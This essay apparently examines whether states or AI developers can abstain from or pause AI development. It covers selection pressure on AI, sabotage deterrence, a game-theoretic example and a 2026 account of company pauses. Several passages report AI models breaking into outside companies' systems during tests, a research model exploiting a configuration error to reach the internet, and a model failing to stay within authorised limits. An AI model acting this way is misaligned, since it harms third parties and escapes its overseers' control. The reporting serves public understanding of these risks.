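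No society has yet run without human labour, so the best evidence comes from partial comparisons. Drago cites oil states, where rulers can get rich without a productive population and often treat their people badly, although Qatar shares much of its wealth. A commenter on Kulveit's post thought soldiers mattered more than workers. On this view, rulers began to treat ordinary people better when firearms made mass armies valuable, and would stop if AI weapons made such armies useless. Kulveit replied that rulers can use one form of power to gain another, since a ruler with enough oil money can hire mercenaries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for all assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

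Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects a loss of control for a different reason. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he applied three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. He expects companies to keep and copy the AIs that do best, and AIs to become more selfish as a result. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. That definition would include an AI that helps engineers build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand.

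The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets these minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Evolution in the wild works through small random changes passed from parents to offspring, whereas AI engineers make large planned changes and borrow ideas from many sources. They think AI development is more like the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. But they agree that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

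Their comparison with domestication is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce AIs that want to dominate. It is less reassuring about traits that a breeder can't see, such as Hendrycks's example of AIs being hard to understand. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army at war would choose whichever AI won battles. The comparison also doesn't answer the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a company could hand its decisions to perfectly obedient AIs just to keep up with its competitors.

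If adopters do lose control, a country can't preserve its self-government by keeping up with its rivals. It would be in something like the position of the Tlaxcalans after they had helped Cortés. Abstaining wouldn't protect its neighbour either if, as Kulveit and his co-authors expect, the loss of human control is global. An abstainer would have to persuade other countries to hold back as well.

### Sabotage before the leader wins

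*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. It suggests that if only one country had such AI, that country might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But the Aztecs could not reach the workshops in Spain, while a modern state may be able to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished. The paper bases a system of deterrence on this possibility.

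If a state tried to gain sole control, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that rivals would sabotage its efforts before it succeeded, with anything from cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on datacentres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on what would trigger each level of response, make datacentres more transparent and build them far from cities.

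The historical examples that Hendrycks and his co-authors give are not very encouraging. They recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large arsenals. A strike on an American or Chinese datacentre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Deciding which projects deserve sabotage is also hard, because in the same paper they encourage states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. They list setting thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

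*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds them up. It also notes that deterrence has a serious weakness, because better surveillance and computer security, partly developed by AI, may eventually make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

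A country that abstains from AI could sabotage its rivals' projects instead, since damaging a datacentre may be easier than building a better one. Mostly large states with nuclear weapons and good intelligence services would have this option, because a small country could not credibly threaten the United States or China. Even a large abstainer might need advanced AI of its own to break into a well-defended project. Once one country was ahead, it could also use sabotage to stop an abstainer from catching up.

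### A two-player illustration

A simple example with invented figures shows how the danger to adopters changes the argument. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI. If only one builds it, the builder gains 20 and the abstainer loses 30. If both build or both abstain, neither gains an advantage. Building also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if one country builds and 7% if both do.

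A country that builds alone has an expected result of 20 − 50 = −30, because a 5% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 50. The country that abstains also has this expected loss, so its expected result is −30 − 50 = −80. The table gives each country's expected result for three levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if one builds / if both build | Both abstain | Sole builder | Sole abstainer | Both build |
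|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0 | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| 1% / 1.4% | 0 | 10 | −40 | −14 |
| 5% / 7% | 0 | −30 | −80 | −70 |

With no risk of catastrophe, each country does better by building, regardless of what the other does. The Māori tribes in the Musket Wars were in roughly this position. At a 5% risk, mutual abstention is stable because a country that built alone would see its payoff fall from 0 to −30. But if one country is already building, the other does slightly better by building too, with a payoff of −70 instead of −80. Mutual building is therefore also stable, even though both countries would prefer that neither built.

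If the risk from a sole builder is 1%, mutual abstention fails too, because a country that builds alone can expect to gain 10. With the figures in the table, each country builds regardless of what the other does, and both end up at −14 when they could have had 0 by abstaining. With a gain of 20 and a catastrophe costing 1,000, mutual abstention holds only if the risk from a sole builder is above 2%.

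When the risk is high, a country does better to abstain even if it is only moderately confident that its rival will too. Suppose it thinks its rival will abstain with probability *q*. In the 5% case, its expected value is −80(1 − *q*) if it abstains and −30*q* − 70(1 − *q*) if it builds, so abstaining is better when *q* is above 25%.

Disagreement about the risk is a bigger problem. If one government thinks the 5% row is right and the other thinks the 1% row is, the second will build regardless of what the first does. If the first knows this, it will build too, although it expects to lose 70. One optimistic government is enough to ruin the agreement, even if it is wrong about the risk. Shared evidence about how dangerous AI is may therefore encourage restraint as much as inspections do.

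Sabotage can help when the risk seems low. Suppose that in the 1% case the builder of a sabotaged project loses 15 and there is no catastrophe. Building alone then stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 40%. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which could turn a failed project into a war.

The example also has only two players. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of holding back and decided independently, all ten would hold back only about 35% of the time. A developer that pauses on its own, as some did in 2026, has to consider how many others could continue and how quickly they would catch up.

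## Pauses by AI developers in 2026 and how rivals responded

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules about the protection its models need. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

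The change follows the logic of the displacement argument, since a company that stops while close rivals continue may lose its place to them. In the earlier two-player example, the sole abstainer did worst at every level of risk. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If a lead of a few months doesn't count as significant, the new policy will almost never require a pause.

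The newsletter Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, soon looked premature. Between August and December, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work twice, although no rival had agreed to do the same. This unilateral restraint was mild, since both companies stopped for weeks and always meant to start again. Their pauses therefore can't show whether a society could give up AI for decades. They are better evidence of what a developer loses by pausing briefly and whether its competitors wait.

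### What the companies stopped

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | an attack by its models on another company, and signs that its next model was very good at hacking | some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | two weeks, but longer for the largest run | smaller training runs, other research, products |
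| Anthropic, August | break-ins by its models during tests | external cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training | several weeks | model releases |
| OpenAI, September | a research model's unauthorised internet access | training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | products already on sale |
| Anthropic, November | no incident, but a higher safety standard | the first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks | smaller experiments, model releases |

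In July, models in a security test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This attack led to OpenAI's first pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next flagship model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at this level as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

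OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and thought the slowdown would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later.

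The new safeguards may set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did, because they create ongoing delays and computing demands that a competitor with looser standards avoids. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff also had to pause any activity that seemed to cross a critical security boundary if they could not rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. Many of Astra's workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

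OpenAI paused training for the second time after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts at 11 days, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had paused in solidarity could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

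The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved a product, the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling a release probably takes more restraint than stopping training for 11 days, because a new model can bring in money at once. But OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2, on the market by the end of November, so it had given up only one version.

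### Anthropic's delay and its critics

Anthropic's first pause was similar to OpenAI's. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and in a post on 31 August it described the work it had stopped. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

The second pause was unusual because nothing had gone wrong. In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable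 to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments would recover some of the lost time, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with security by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

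Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that any of this matters much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see when it begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. In its share prospectus on 26 October, the company had told investors about a delay of "more than a month", five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. It also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

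The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real, as the critic concedes, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. The length of the delay is harder to check. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in August, when online commenters pointed out that outsiders can't distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly. A rival deciding whether to slow down too has the same difficulty.

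### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI's competitors kept launching models. On 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first. Both companies must have been preparing these models for months, so neither release was a reaction to the pause. But the releases show that even a developer whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace kept competing.

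Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. On that view, each company can judge its own models and hold back the dangerous ones. This works if a dangerous model mainly hurts the company that releases it, but the July attack hurt a different company.

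Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, according to the longer Chinese version of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article notes that fewer new models could mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Investors were impatient too, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed when its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, because Anthropic was growing much faster.

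In August the technology columnist Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier was "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect because AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. By the end of September, one company had stopped training its best models while two others had launched new ones.

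On 7 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to score AI models, with 53 points each. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI's September pause can't explain the change in ranking, because it had barely begun when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. If the pause hurt OpenAI, the damage would appear in models it released later.

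OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. The newspaper's unnamed sources largely blamed GPT-6.2's slow start. The pauses may have contributed, but OpenAI was already growing more slowly than Anthropic before the first of them.

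Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei published his essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought its six-week delay would cost.

### How quickly a lead disappears

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year for two years. If a pause delays a company's progress by its full length, a two-week pause would set it back about half a point and a six-week pause about 1.6 points, both small compared with the best score at the time, 167. A one-year pause would set it back 14 points, more than the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and some of the leading models of late 2024.

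Six weeks can still matter in a close race, since it is half of a three-month lead. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. In October he had described a larger loss, after Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

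Open models also limit how long a leading developer can pause and keep its advantage. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models took about three months on average to match the best models' scores on its index. At that pace, a leading developer would keep most of its advantage over open models if it paused for two weeks, but would lose all of it if it paused for six months. The estimate is more than a year old, and three months may be too short because a model can match another's test scores without being as useful in practice.

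These comparisons assume that followers keep moving at the same speed when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train their models on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and use published research and stolen secrets. The article compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind the leader.

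If that is right, the effect of a slowdown depends on what the leader slows. Suppose copying is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American companies keep building models but delay each release by an extra six months. The Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to copy, and the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change.

Restricting the companies' computing power would shrink the lead more. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could probably still stay ahead, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. In an invented example, the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year. A developer that gives up a third of its planned supply then falls about three and a half months behind schedule, and one that gives up half falls six months behind. A six-month delay would use up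 nearly the whole American lead if Chinese progress continued unchanged. So ChinaTalk's conclusion is fairly safe for moderate limits but much less safe for severe ones.

ChinaTalk's argument also applies only to a leader whose followers depend on it. It may hold for the United States as a whole, but it applies only weakly to Anthropic if Anthropic slows alone, because Chinese developers can copy OpenAI or Google instead. Anthropic's American rivals do their own frontier research and would lose little from having one fewer competitor to learn from.

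The Chinese developers who are six months behind never stopped working on AI, and they have kept their engineers, their data centres and their own research. A country that gave up AI altogether would have to rebuild all three before it could follow anyone closely, so the short lag doesn't show that it could catch up quickly.

### Attempts to slow down together

More than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Press reports listed by The AI Daily Brief describe it as a request for the US government to help pace AI development. The letter was about preparing to slow down if necessary, and people soon began to argue about when that would be. The July attack made the argument more urgent. In August Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in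 the meantime".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted the industry to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders could verify, instead of each company deciding as it went along.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

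Evaluators inside a company could solve part of the problem that Anthropic's critic raised, because they could see whether a training run had stopped. An agreement without such checks would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. The evaluators would also need to report quickly. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and they had still not verified the company's repairs.

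President Donald Trump opposed any slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. None of its measures limits how fast a company may develop its models.

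The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular discussion, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Washington announced both on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. The channel could keep an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not commit either country to restrain its AI development, so neither can treat it as a reason to slow down.

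In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is the displacement argument that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and thinks people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

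The essay proposes a federal law instead. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. To limit the pace of frontier development, the law would also make a company wait about 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic's own version of this rule is a 14-day wait. The difference suggests that a company may accept a much longer wait if its American competitors have to accept it too.

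The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind these proposals. Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that its safety practices pressure other companies to copy them. He grants that being ahead also pushes rivals to build more powerful models sooner, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, and therefore thinks that competing on both safety and capabilities isn't worth the acceleration it causes.

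OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, came out a few hours after Amodei's. It argues for a limit on how much more capable than people AI may become, and says the limit could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

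OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare. The proposal also does not specify what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Companies may not be free to make such an agreement themselves. If competitors agree to produce less, regulators may treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a shared slowdown would be legal. A law would remove that obstacle and bind companies that don't want to slow down, such as Meta. It would need support in Washington, where Lotz expects the balance of power to shift soon and reports growing calls to restrict AI development.
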